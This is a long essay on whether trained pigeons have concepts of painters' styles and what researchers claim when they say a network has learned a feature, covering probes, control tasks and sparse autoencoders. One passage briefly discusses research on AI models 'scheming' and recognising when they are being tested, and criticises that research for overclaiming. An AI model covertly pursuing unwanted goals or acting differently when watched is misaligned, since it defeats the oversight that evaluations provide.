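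The second test is easier to imagine with pigeons. Troje and colleagues' birds had used brightness to tell men's faces from women's, but learned to do without it when the experimenters made the faces equally bright. Food had taught the birds that brightness no longer helped, and a simple adjustment of weights would produce the same apparent revision of the evidence. It would be more impressive if a bird stopped relying on a cue without food to correct it, because the cue conflicted with other things the bird knew about the picture.

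### Noticing one's own mistakes

Allen later turned this idea into a more definite proposal. In the version that Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, defends, it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of X if it meets three conditions:

1. It systematically tells some Xs from some things that aren't Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
3. It can learn to tell them apart better as a result of detecting those errors.

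Allen's reason is that detecting an error requires a standard of comparison. If a bird can tell that it has just misjudged a picture, it must have some representation of the class separate from the impression that misled it, and none of this requires language.

Read loosely, the conditions are far too easy to meet, and every bird in the 1995 experiment would pass. A pigeon that pecks at a Picasso and gets no food has been shown its mistake, and it will do better next time. The second condition is interesting only if it requires the bird to notice the error before the food fails to arrive.

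An experimenter could test this by letting the bird change its answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pigeon sorts 80 of 100 paintings correctly and may then switch keys before learning whether it was right. If it switches on 10 of its 20 errors and 8 of its 80 correct choices, its score rises only from 80 to 82. But it has switched on 50% of its errors and only 10% of its correct choices, which suggests that it can often tell when it has gone wrong. Another explanation might be that the bird saw the painting better when it looked for longer. To meet the third condition, its first choices would also have to improve over time, still without food rewards. Nobody gave the 1995 birds a chance to correct themselves in this way.

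Allen presents his approach as empirical. He says that the conditions are good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept but don't define what having one is. Similarly, blood on someone's socks may be good grounds for suspecting a murder, although socks have nothing to do with what murder is. One objection is that the comparison fails because we already know what murder is, and so can judge whether bloody socks are evidence of it, but we have no such prior understanding of animal concepts. Experiments can show whether a pigeon detects its errors, but they can't show that detecting errors is good grounds for crediting it with a concept, because that is a conceptual claim.

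The objection seems right, but it doesn't weaken the proposal much, because Lea's test and Keller and Schoenfeld's definition depend on conceptual claims too. The objection does mean that someone who rejects Allen's account of concepts needn't change their mind when an animal passes.

### The case against concepts in animals

The philosopher Donald Davidson rejected accounts of this kind. He accepted that animals discriminate well and learn from their mistakes, but denied that this gives them concepts or beliefs. He argued that a dog could believe a cat has gone up a tree only if it had the concepts of a cat and a tree, which require many other beliefs, such as that cats are alive and can climb. The dog would also have to understand that a belief can be wrong. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find none, my surprise involves the idea that what I believed differed from what was really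 there. Davidson thought that only a creature with language could have this idea of objective truth.

His argument is quite strong when applied to the pigeons trained on paintings. A pigeon that pecks at a Monet might be thinking "a Monet", "a garden", "nothing angular here" or "seed". Its pecks fit all of these, and it is hard to see which of its other beliefs could decide between them. Allen and Hauser reply to a similar worry that we may be unable to say which concept an animal has and still have good reason to think it has one. That may support the claim that animals have concepts, but it doesn't support the claim that pigeons have a concept of Monet's style in particular.

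The claim that having beliefs requires understanding that beliefs can be false is easier to dispute. A toddler who looks for a toy in the wrong box seems to have a false belief, and it would be odd to deny this just because the toddler doesn't yet have the idea of a false belief. Allen's second condition, that a creature notices its own errors, is a middle position. Such a creature treats the world as something it can get wrong, whether or not it can think about truth.

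Nick Chater and Cecilia Heyes raised a different objection in 1994. They argued that psychologists had no coherent account of what an animal concept would be. Aguilera (2011), in *Conceptos Animales*, sets out their case, which goes through the three theories of human concepts that they thought available:

- A concept might be a definition, as "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Chater and Heyes held that this theory is about the words of a language, so it can't apply to animals.
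- It might be a store of remembered examples. A pigeon may well have such a store, but a shared response or reward is all that holds the examples together. That can't explain how people draw inferences (if it's a dog, it's a mammal) or how they put one thing into several categories.
- It might be a prototype, a summary of the features that members tend to have. This theory could work without language. But Chater and Heyes thought that no experiment could distinguish an animal's prototype from ordinary generalisation between similar stimuli.

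The point about remembered examples applies to equivalence tests. Vaughan's pigeons learned to group the slides only through reward, so a sceptic can say that they did so without taking the slides to be members of any category.

Aguilera replies that Chater and Heyes use the wrong kind of theory. Theories based on definitions, examples or prototypes describe how the mind stores concepts, whereas the question about animals is what a creature must be able to do to have one. She thinks we should settle that before looking for the structures responsible. She also points out that the lack of a theory of concepts without language doesn't show that such a theory is impossible. Both replies seem correct, but neither meets Chater and Heyes's practical challenge to find something a pigeon could do that generalisation and shared rewards wouldn't explain.

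### Sorting one thing in two ways, and thinking about absent things

Some philosophers have tried to meet that challenge with requirements that animals could satisfy without language. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) require an animal to represent a property separately from the objects that have it. The animal must recognise that one object has several properties and that different objects share a property. It must also treat red as one colour among others, and not just as a signal for a response. Their main example is Alex, a grey parrot that could name either the colour or the shape of the same object, depending on the question.

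The pigeons trained on paintings only ever had to sort them by painter. An experimenter could give them something like Alex's task by using a tone to signal whether to sort by painter or by subject, such as landscapes against portraits. The bird would then have to peck different keys for the same Monet landscape, depending on the tone. A pigeon might still learn a separate rule for each combination of tone and type of picture, so the experimenter would also need new paintings and perhaps a new pair of painters.

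Elisabeth Camp (2009) emphasises recombination and independence from the stimulus. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is angry should also be able to think that Ann is angry. Camp argues that this ability is of little use to a creature that can think only about what is in front of it. The creature must also be able to represent things that aren't there, for example when it works out how to bring about something it wants. Camp treats both abilities as matters of degree, so an animal may have concepts to some extent.

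Pigeons haven't done well at recombination. Jitsumori and Matsuzawa's birds learned to tell upright people from inverted ones but couldn't apply what they had learned to cars and chairs. If they had a concept of being upside down, they couldn't combine it freely with other things.

*Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (2026) reports what looks like stronger evidence. Pigeons used a touchscreen to steer a figure, the pacman, towards a target. They had learned in separate phases to steer it around barriers and through a portal. In a later test, they combined these skills in a new order, going around a barrier to a portal and then straight to a banana. They also used the portal to reach the banana immediately, although they had practised that only with a green spot as the target. The researchers think that the banana and the green spot had become equivalent because both led to the same reward, and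 that each step of the route brought the bird to a situation that prompted the next step. If so, the birds could have recombined what they had learned without thinking about anything that wasn't in view. Lea proposed equivalence as a sign of a concept, but here it is part of an explanation that doesn't require insight.

### Who has to prove what

With so little direct evidence, the answer depends largely on what one should assume by default. Comparative psychologists often appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule from C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of their field. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher psychological process if a lower one explains it fairly well. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, distinguishes two readings of the rule. Many psychologists take it to mean that one should assume a lower process until someone shows that only a higher one can explain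 the result. On the weaker reading, which Buckner adopts, one should stay agnostic when either kind of process could explain it.

The weaker reading is easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* warns against calling the simple explanation the "null hypothesis". In statistics, the design of the experiment and the statistical test justify requiring researchers to reject the null hypothesis before they claim an effect. Nothing comparable justifies favouring one account of an animal's mind over another. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that sceptics who want their view to be the default must give a reason for it.

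A few simple statistics were enough for simulated pigeons to reproduce most of the 1995 results, and Troje and colleagues found that real pigeons used brightness. This evidence, rather than a general rule that simpler explanations are better, makes it reasonable to think that the pigeons trained on paintings relied on simple visual properties.

Buckner's main concern is a bias in the other direction. He thinks researchers hold animals to a standard of human performance that few humans meet, and calls this "anthropofabulation". His chief example is the debate over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and want. Sceptics require chimpanzees to have a very abstract and general grasp of mental states, but Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic, has conceded that people don't rely on that ability in most of their everyday dealings with each other. To correct the bias, Buckner recommends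 David Hume's principle that an explanation of something both people and animals do should apply to both.

People don't usually think about art history when they tell a Monet from a Picasso. Someone who had never heard of either painter could learn in a few minutes to sort the 1995 slides by their general look. If we credit that person with a concept without checking whether they know what impressionism is, it would be unfair to deny pigeons one because they don't.

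Buckner also warns against demanding too much reliability. When mistakes of one kind do little harm, an animal may do best to make many of them. Suppose a peck takes a pigeon 1 unit of effort and a food reward is worth 20. The bird should peck whenever the chance of food is above 1 in 20. It would then peck at many Picassos that it was fairly sure wouldn't bring food, and its low score would reflect a sensible use of effort rather than poor recognition.

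These are good reasons not to read too much into a pigeon's failures, but they are weaker reasons to think that pigeons have concepts. If the person sorting slides goes by general look, Hume's principle suggests that neither species needs a concept of impressionism for the task. Unlike the pigeon, though, the person could also pass many of the other tests. For example, a person who is told that one of the Monets is a forgery will understand that it isn't a Monet, although it looks just as it did before.

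The table lists the requirements roughly from the least to the most demanding, with the verdict for the birds of 1995.

| Requirement | 1995 birds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Treat members of a class alike, including new ones, and treat other things differently | Passed | They sorted new Monets and Picassos as they had been trained to |
| Apply a new lesson about some members to the rest, by more than resemblance | Never tested | Other pigeons have passed with arbitrary classes and failed with photographs |
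| Work out untrained matches by symmetry and transitivity | Never tested | Other pigeons have generally failed |
| Use information about the class in various situations, and revise what counts as evidence | Never tested | Other pigeons have dropped a cue, but only when food taught them to |
| Detect their own errors and improve as a result | Never tested | They had no chance to correct a choice before the feeder did |
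| Sort the same thing in more than one way | Never tested | They learned only one way to sort the paintings |
| Recombine concepts freely and think about absent things | Never tested | Other pigeons have recombined actions, with each step in view |
| Understand that a belief can be false, which on Davidson's view takes language | Failed | No test is needed, since pigeons have no language |

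## What is claimed when a network is said to have learned a feature

Most researchers who report a feature in a network are making a much weaker claim than that the network has a concept. It is often hard to tell how much weaker, because the word "feature" is used for several claims that need different evidence.

The word "feature" also has two meanings. It can mean a property of the input, such as the fur or feathers that help a network tell animals from objects, or, as here, a unit or direction inside the network that stands for such a property. In philosophers' terms, the unit or direction is the vehicle and the property is its content. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to research on networks. Disagreements are usually about the content, since anyone who has the network can read off its numbers and identify the vehicle.

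### Five things a "Monet direction" could be

A hypothetical network names the painter of any picture it receives. In one of its middle layers, researchers find a direction along which activations average 8 for Monets and 2 for everyone else's paintings, so they call it the Monet direction. That name could stand for any of the claims in this table.

| Claim | What would make it true | Closest demand on a pigeon |
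|---|---|---|
| The direction correlates with Monet | Its total is usually higher for new Monets than for other new paintings | Sort new paintings correctly |
| It responds to Monet's style and not to what usually goes with it | Its total stays high for Monets with dark skies and no water, and low for bright river scenes by other painters | Keep sorting correctly when low-level cues change |
| The network uses it | Without it, the network gets worse at naming Monets and hardly changes otherwise | Change its choices when the experimenter changes the cue it supposedly relies on |
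| It can misrepresent | When the network takes a Monet for a Renoir, the total is too low, and raising it corrects the answer | Make mistakes that come from misjudging the picture |
| The network has the concept | It can do more with Monet's style than recognise it, such as apply a new lesson about a few Monets to the rest | The same |

The averages of 8 and 2 support only the claim of correlation. The claims about use and about style could each be true without the other. The network might use the direction to name Monets even if the direction followed only bright skies. Or the direction might follow Monet's style closely while the later layers ignored it, just as a thermometer on the wall has no effect on heating that runs on a timer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that researchers can decode a feature from a large network even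 if it contributes little to what the network does.

### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three widely accepted conditions on representation into tests. A network's activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding writes about language, but the tests work for pictures too.

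The test for information is a probe. In information theory, the information that activity carries about the painter is the uncertainty about the painter beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activity:

I(painter; activity) = H(painter) − H(painter | activity)

If half of the pictures are Monets and half are Picassos, the uncertainty about the painter is 1 bit before the network's activity is known. A probe uses that activity to give each painter a probability, and its penalty for a picture is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. A probe that always gave the right painter 87% would have an average penalty of about 0.2 bits. No probe's average penalty can be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once the activity is known, so the activity must carry at least about 0.8 bits about the painter.

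Finding a feature with a probe is a weak result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a language network's activity contains exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Processing can preserve or lose information about the input, but can't add any. Likewise, a painting's pixels already contain all the information about the painting that the network receives. A powerful enough probe could learn to recognise Monets on its own, from the pixels or from any layer that preserves the picture, so its success wouldn't show that the network had learned a Monet feature.

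Much therefore depends on the criterion of use. Harding tests it by reducing the information about the painter, leaving everything else in the activity as it was, and checking whether the network's answers get worse. Nobody knows how the later layers use the activity, so Harding trains many probes that could plausibly resemble those layers and requires a change that makes all their predictions about the painter less certain. Probes for other properties, such as brightness or sharpness, should give nearly the same readings as before. Otherwise the network might fail on Monets because the change had damaged its information about edges. Troje and colleagues did something similar by changing the images instead of the internal activity, when they swapped the brightness of men's and women's faces.

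Sometimes no change to a network's activity can separate two properties. If nearly all the Monets in training had bright skies, any change that reduces the information about Monet may also reduce the information about skies. Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which of the two the activity represents. That seems right, and the same could be true of the 1995 pigeons. If Monet's style and a certain layout always appeared together in a bird's training pictures, there may be no fact about which of them it learned.

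Philosophers generally agree, as Buckner notes in discussing animal minds, that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. This criterion separates representing something from merely correlating with it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the old example of smoke, which carries information about fire. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict account, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only when there is one, so it can't misrepresent.

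In Harding's example, a language network wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. Perhaps its activity marks "waltzes" as a verb. To find out, a researcher would shift the activity until the probes read "noun", keep the other readings steady, and see whether the network now accepts the sentence. If it does, the network made the mistake because it misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb.

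This test could mislead us about the Monet direction. Suppose the direction actually tracks how much brighter the top of a picture is than the bottom. A Monet with a dark sky gets a total of 1, and the network answers "Picasso". That total correctly reflects the dark sky, but raising it to 8 changes the answer to "Monet", so the direction seems to have misrepresented the painting. A probe for the brightness difference would reveal the problem, because its reading would change too, but only if someone had thought to train one.

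*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a list of signs of representation needn't include misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which may be fine for practical purposes but not for a general theory. On Harding's account, the same direction could represent Monet when the network names painters but not when it describes what a picture shows.

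Harding's criteria are much less demanding than those for animal concepts. Allen's conditions, for example, require an animal to detect its own errors, whereas Harding requires only that the activity can be wrong, and the researcher can be the one who detects the error. Harding also says that the claims are about components of a network, not the network as a whole, so even a direction that met all three criteria perfectly would not show that the network has a concept of Monet. Harding treats representation as a matter of degree, so a direction would not meet the criteria perfectly anyway.

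### When the feature is a belief

Some claims about features are more ambitious. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, to have something like beliefs. They look for internal activity that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. Such activity should meet four requirements, each to a degree:

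- **Accuracy:** the marks should mostly be right where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they should be logically consistent and survive rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the activity should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
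- **Use:** the model should rely on the marks in producing its output.

The accuracy requirement resembles Davidson's advice to begin interpreting a speaker by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs, but his advice now supports a test for beliefs in machines.

Accuracy alone isn't enough, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, where many other properties correlate with truth. A probe that seems to detect "true" may be detecting "easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined another team's probes, which were over 80% accurate on common facts, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Coherence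 doesn't solve the problem either, since what most Westerners believe may be fairly coherent too.

Uniformity has a close counterpart in animal research. Jitsumori and Matsuzawa's pigeons could tell upright from inverted people but not cars, so they had no uniform representation of uprightness. Similarly, a direction that worked for Monet's landscapes but failed for his portraits would be a poor candidate for his style. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly because a probe that works across subjects could show what a model represents as true where nobody knows the answer. But they also report weak evidence against uniformity, from a study in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

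To test whether a model uses the marks, they change them and see whether the model does worse. Suppose a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. If researchers change its activity so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, it should recommend something worse, perhaps a newspaper. The effect of changing a grammatical feature is predictable. For example, changing "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely to follow than "are". The effect of a belief, however, depends on everything else the model is doing. A model trying to deceive someone would also need true beliefs, but it would write something different.

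Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models partly because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on them. An economist can offer a person a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, and see which they choose. A language model can't collect the dollar, and might not care about it. Pigeons are easier to test because a hungry bird does care about wheat, and the experimenter can infer something about what it expects from how fast it pecks. But the experimenter can't return a pigeon's brain to the state it was in before the test, as they could with a model.

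### Warnings in both directions

Some researchers who compare work on AI with work on animals mainly warn against reading too much into the results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of whether AI systems "scheme", meaning covertly pursue goals that people don't want them to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

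Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming: it relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, has unclear theories, and uses words such as "pretend" and "know" that the results don't justify. One of their examples applies directly to features. Language models can often tell transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and some researchers concluded that the models know when someone is testing them. They reply that, by the same reasoning, a network that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones would know whether its own computer is indoors.

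Their point about anecdotes also applies to features. Researchers often illustrate a feature with the inputs that activate it most. Nine Monets in a row look convincing, as "water bird" did, but they leave out the thousands of pictures that activate the feature moderately.

Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends testing explanations the way psychologists test one another's. In 2007, a team reported that infants who had watched two puppets preferred the one that helped a third puppet up a hill to the one that pushed it down. Five years later, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they added a bounce to the pushing scenes, or moved it there from the helping scenes, the infants' choices seemed to depend on the bounce. The first team's lead author responded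 with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a replication by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges essential and says they are rare in AI. The experiment with inverted Monets needed a similar exchange, because explanations based on objects and on brightness predicted much the same result.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post, makes a similar argument about vision. It reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues see remarkably little evidence that networks recognise objects the way people do, despite the networks' high scores. They call for severe tests, meaning tests that a claim would probably fail if it were false. By that standard, high accuracy on new photographs is a poor test for both networks and pigeons.

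Other researchers worry more about underestimating networks. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extends the charge of anthropofabulation from sceptics about animals to critics of neural networks. Critics complain, for example, that networks need millions of pictures where a child needs one. But ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant many different views of it, which the brain may replay during sleep, so Buckner thinks it may be fair to count this as tens of thousands of examples. Critics also point out that networks assign ordinary labels to meaningless patterns. But when experimenters made people choose from a list of labels, as the network had to, people could predict the network's choices very well. A pigeon with one key for cats and another for cars also can't answer "neither".

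Buckner also objects to critics who demand "real" or "genuine" learning, since they can raise the standard whenever a system meets it. Anyone who denies that a direction is a genuine Monet feature should say whether it does not vary with Monet's style, has no effect on the network's answers, or lacks something else.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that failures can be as misleading as successes. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback on such sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. Networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic memorised answers, like the pigeons that memorised pictures. They had already formed a general method for solving new problems too, but the memorised answers kept interfering with it until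 later training removed them. A low score on new problems therefore didn't show that the general method was missing. Similarly, a pigeon that does worse on new Monets may have learned something general that its memory of particular pictures sometimes overrides.

Millière and Rathkopf also reject the assumption that a method must be like ours to count. If a network picked out every kind of Monet by tiny textures that no person would notice, it would be a mistake to dismiss the feature just because people recognize Monets differently.

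Work from 2026 mostly combines these warnings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out. *Just aware enough* (2026), which is about awareness, recommends evaluating a system's abilities rather than its performance on isolated tasks, and designing tasks to suit the system. These recommendations are sensible, but they leave open how much evidence is enough for a claim about a feature.

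### How far the standards carry over

The standards for ruling out other explanations apply to networks with little change, because a cue that correlates with Monet causes the same problem whether a pigeon or a network picks it up. The requirements for a concept are relevant only if someone claims that the network has a concept. A network's inability to notice its own mistakes is therefore not a good reason to reject a modest claim about a direction.

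In some ways, networks are far easier to study than pigeons. A pigeon may learn from the tests, but a researcher can fix a network's weights and show it a million altered Monets without changing it. If the training pictures are available, the researcher can count how many of the Monets have bright skies, then train a second network on pictures in which the sky doesn't help identify the painter. Harding adds that a network's task is usually easier to specify, because training improves a stated measure of success, although many models now go through several stages with different measures.

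Running a thousand tests on copies of one network is like running a thousand tests on one pigeon. Researchers can learn a lot about that network this way, but little about whether others would learn the same thing. To find that out, they would have to train several networks from different starting weights.

Being able to examine every part of a network also makes it easier to find a matching feature by chance. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned a million features, none of which has anything to do with painters, and each ranks ten Monets and ten Picassos at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty paintings rank highest, so about five of the features would rank all the Monets above all the Picassos by chance. Testing on new paintings would rule out nearly all of these, but not a feature that separates the two painters by responding to bright skies.

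Two papers question whether the animal standards are enough. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) presents its subject as an extension of comparative psychology, but stresses that artificial systems are engineered. Their training, safety tuning and current instructions can all change how they seem to think. Unlike pigeons, they can also explain themselves fluently. A language model can write a good essay on Monet's brushwork, so Davidson's reason for denying concepts to pigeons doesn't obviously apply to it. But the essay wouldn't show what a particular direction in the model stands for. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) supports using methods from animal and child psychology, but leaves open whether ideas about intelligence drawn from living things will need adapting or replacing.

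Human labels cause a further problem, because people looking for a Monet feature in a network already know what a Monet is. They choose the pictures, label them and train the probe, so some of the probe's ability to pick out Monets may come from the labels. Pigeon experimenters also choose the classes, but the bird has to learn them through food rewards and act on them. With a sparse autoencoder, people label the features after it has been trained.

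Those names may be wrong, since a network can use properties that people would never consider. Mitchell's group gave language models puzzles made of coloured grids, with each colour written as a number. For one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, a model proposed a rule based on the sizes of those numbers. The numbers were arbitrary, and people looking at the coloured grids never saw them. A feature called "Monet" might similarly respond to a pixel pattern that most Monets share but nobody has named.

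## Internal activity that tracks a category, in pigeons and in networks

Evidence that a network has learned a feature usually begins with a difference in activity. For example, a unit or direction has higher values for Monets than for other paintings, and researchers name it after Monet. Neuroscientists have found similar differences in pigeons' brains. In both cases, the activity may correlate with something other than the category it seems to track.

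### Recordings from pigeons looking at paintings

Anderson and colleagues recorded the firing of single neurons in their twelve pigeons once the birds could tell seven Monets from seven Picassos. They used fine implanted wires, which they moved slightly deeper after each session to find new neurons. Four birds had wires in the entopallium, a visual area. Four had them in the mesopallium ventrolaterale, which receives signals from the entopallium and processes them further. The last four had them in the nidopallium caudolaterale, which researchers liken to the prefrontal cortex of mammals because it supports working memory and the control of behaviour. In each group of four, the Monets were S+ for two birds and the Picassos were S+ for the other two.

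The team found 243 neurons that changed their firing when a painting appeared. Most of them fired more, and the team analysed only those. It measured their firing from a tenth of a second after the painting appeared until about when the bird usually started to peck, less than a second later.

| Area | Neurons that responded | Neurons analysed | Firing while the painting was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
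| Entopallium | 84 | 80 | Higher for S+ |
| Mesopallium ventrolaterale | 88 | 77 | Higher for S+ |
| Nidopallium caudolaterale (prefrontal-like) | 71 | 59 | No reliable difference |

The last result is a little surprising, because in an earlier experiment with simple shapes, neurons in the prefrontal-like area had fired differently for shapes that called for a response and shapes that didn't, while the shapes were still on display. With the paintings, a difference appeared only when the food came, and only in the left half of the brain. By then the bird was eating on S+ trials and not on S− trials, and the difference comes from just two birds, so it provides little evidence about the paintings.

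Anderson and colleagues conclude that the two visual areas separate the painters mainly by how the paintings look. The S+ contrast can't establish that, because a bird's S+ paintings don't only share a painter. The bird has also learned that they bring wheat, and it is about to peck when it sees them. A neuron that responded only to expected food would fire more for S+ paintings as soon as the bird recognised them, so the early timing of the difference doesn't show that it is visual. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their task ties reward to the pictures.

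Suppose some neurons fire 12 times a second for Monets and 10 times for Picassos in every bird, regardless of training. They would fire 2 more times a second for S+ than for S− in a Monet S+ bird, and 2 fewer in a Picasso S+ bird. If both groups supply equally many neurons, the difference averages out to zero, so a fixed response to Monet's look would not produce the overall result. Training must have added something, such as an expectation of food, readiness to peck, or a stronger response to the visual properties that had been paired with food. The last is plausible because Pusch and colleagues describe how feedback from rewards allows the prefrontal-like area to shape the responses of visual neurons. In that case, the activity would depend on both the look of the paintings and their reward, and this experiment couldn't separate the two.

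A two-key task would be better. If pecking the Monet key for Monets and the Picasso key for Picassos earned the same food, a difference in firing couldn't come from expecting food for only one painter. The experimenter would also have to swap the keys' positions, so that the firing didn't just reflect which way the bird was about to move.

Even without the reward problem, a higher average for S+ paintings doesn't show that any neuron groups them together. A neuron that fired 24 times a second for one particular Monet and 10 times for each of the other thirteen paintings would also average 12 for Monets and 10 for Picassos. The birds saw only their training paintings during the recordings, so the neurons could have been responding to memorised pictures. Recording the neurons while the birds looked at new paintings would test this.

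Recording from a pigeon's visual neurons while it views inverted paintings would help with the 1995 puzzle. Suppose a bird rewarded for pecking at Monets pecked less when they were upside down. If its neurons still responded differently to those Monets than to Picassos, the oddness of the pictures would be a good explanation for the drop in pecking. If the difference in firing disappeared too, the bird had more likely lost a cue it relied on.

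### A pseudo-category for probes

Another way to separate the effect of painter from that of reward would be to record from birds that had learned a pseudo-category, with Monets and Picassos mixed in both S+ and S−. If their visual neurons showed just as large a difference between S+ and S−, painting style could not explain it. Network researchers have used a similar check on probes since 2019.

A probe combines the activity of many units, so it can pick out a class that no single unit tracks. But it learns from labelled examples, and a flexible enough probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, looked for this problem in probes of ELMo, an early language network. The probes used ELMo's activity to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from 45 possible tags.

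For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up afterwards. A probe can get them right only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang then defined a probe's selectivity:

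selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum for each tag) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo had learned parts of speech. The probe could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising a tag for each word.

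Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and its second layer 96.6%. But the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0, because the probe's accuracy on the random tags was only about 65% for that layer. The first layer may have scored higher on the real tags just because its activity makes it easier to tell which word is present.

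A control task is a pseudo-category, since it can be learned only by memorizing. A pigeon's success with a random set of slides is evidence about the pigeon's memory, while a probe's success with random tags is mostly evidence about the probe, which is the researcher's measuring instrument. Control tasks also allow a transfer test, because a familiar word keeps its random tag in a new sentence. Pigeon pseudo-categories don't allow one.

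High selectivity shows that the activity carries something that goes with the property, beyond what the probe could have memorised, but that something may be a low-level cue. A probe for Monets that reads only how bright the sky is would do well on the real labels. If it couldn't memorise pictures, it would do badly on random labels, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with bright skies as well as with Monet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still teaches Hewitt and Liang's formula, but goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activity "genuinely encodes the target property".

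### How control tasks have changed

Researchers soon objected to the random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, whereas in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it an odd comparison for a task that requires attention to context. Hewitt and Liang's own results support this. Their probe with a single hidden layer scored 92.3% at finding which word each word in a sentence depends on and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was below zero.

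*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar puzzle. Its probe scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on random ones. Those scores would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels measure only the probe's own ability to learn. A random label depends only on the word's identity, which the network's activity contains.

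One alternative is to measure how much work the probe has to do. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the network's activity. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises thousands of words scores poorly even if it makes no mistakes. Comparing how fast pigeons learn real and random classes serves much the same purpose, since both pigeons and probes can eventually get everything right.

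*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses random tags, applying them to parts of speech almost exactly as Hewitt and Liang did. But some newer controls target a particular cue that researchers suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers took internal states from language models that reason in writing before answering, inserted them into other runs, and trained probes to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurred.

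They used two controls. One gave all the states at the same position a single random label, to measure how well a probe could do from position alone. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so that position was as useful as before but the labels no longer matched the individual states. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. These margins are large, because the scores are the same kind of ranking score used in the tree experiments of 1976, where chance is 0.5. The shuffled control is more like the brightness-matched faces that Troje and colleagues showed their pigeons than like a pseudo-category. It gives good evidence that the probes don't rely on position alone, but other shortcuts need their own controls.

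### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

With a probe, someone has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce a layer's activity. Let x be that activity for one input, a list with one number for each unit. The autoencoder first computes how active each of its m features is:

z = f(Ax + a)

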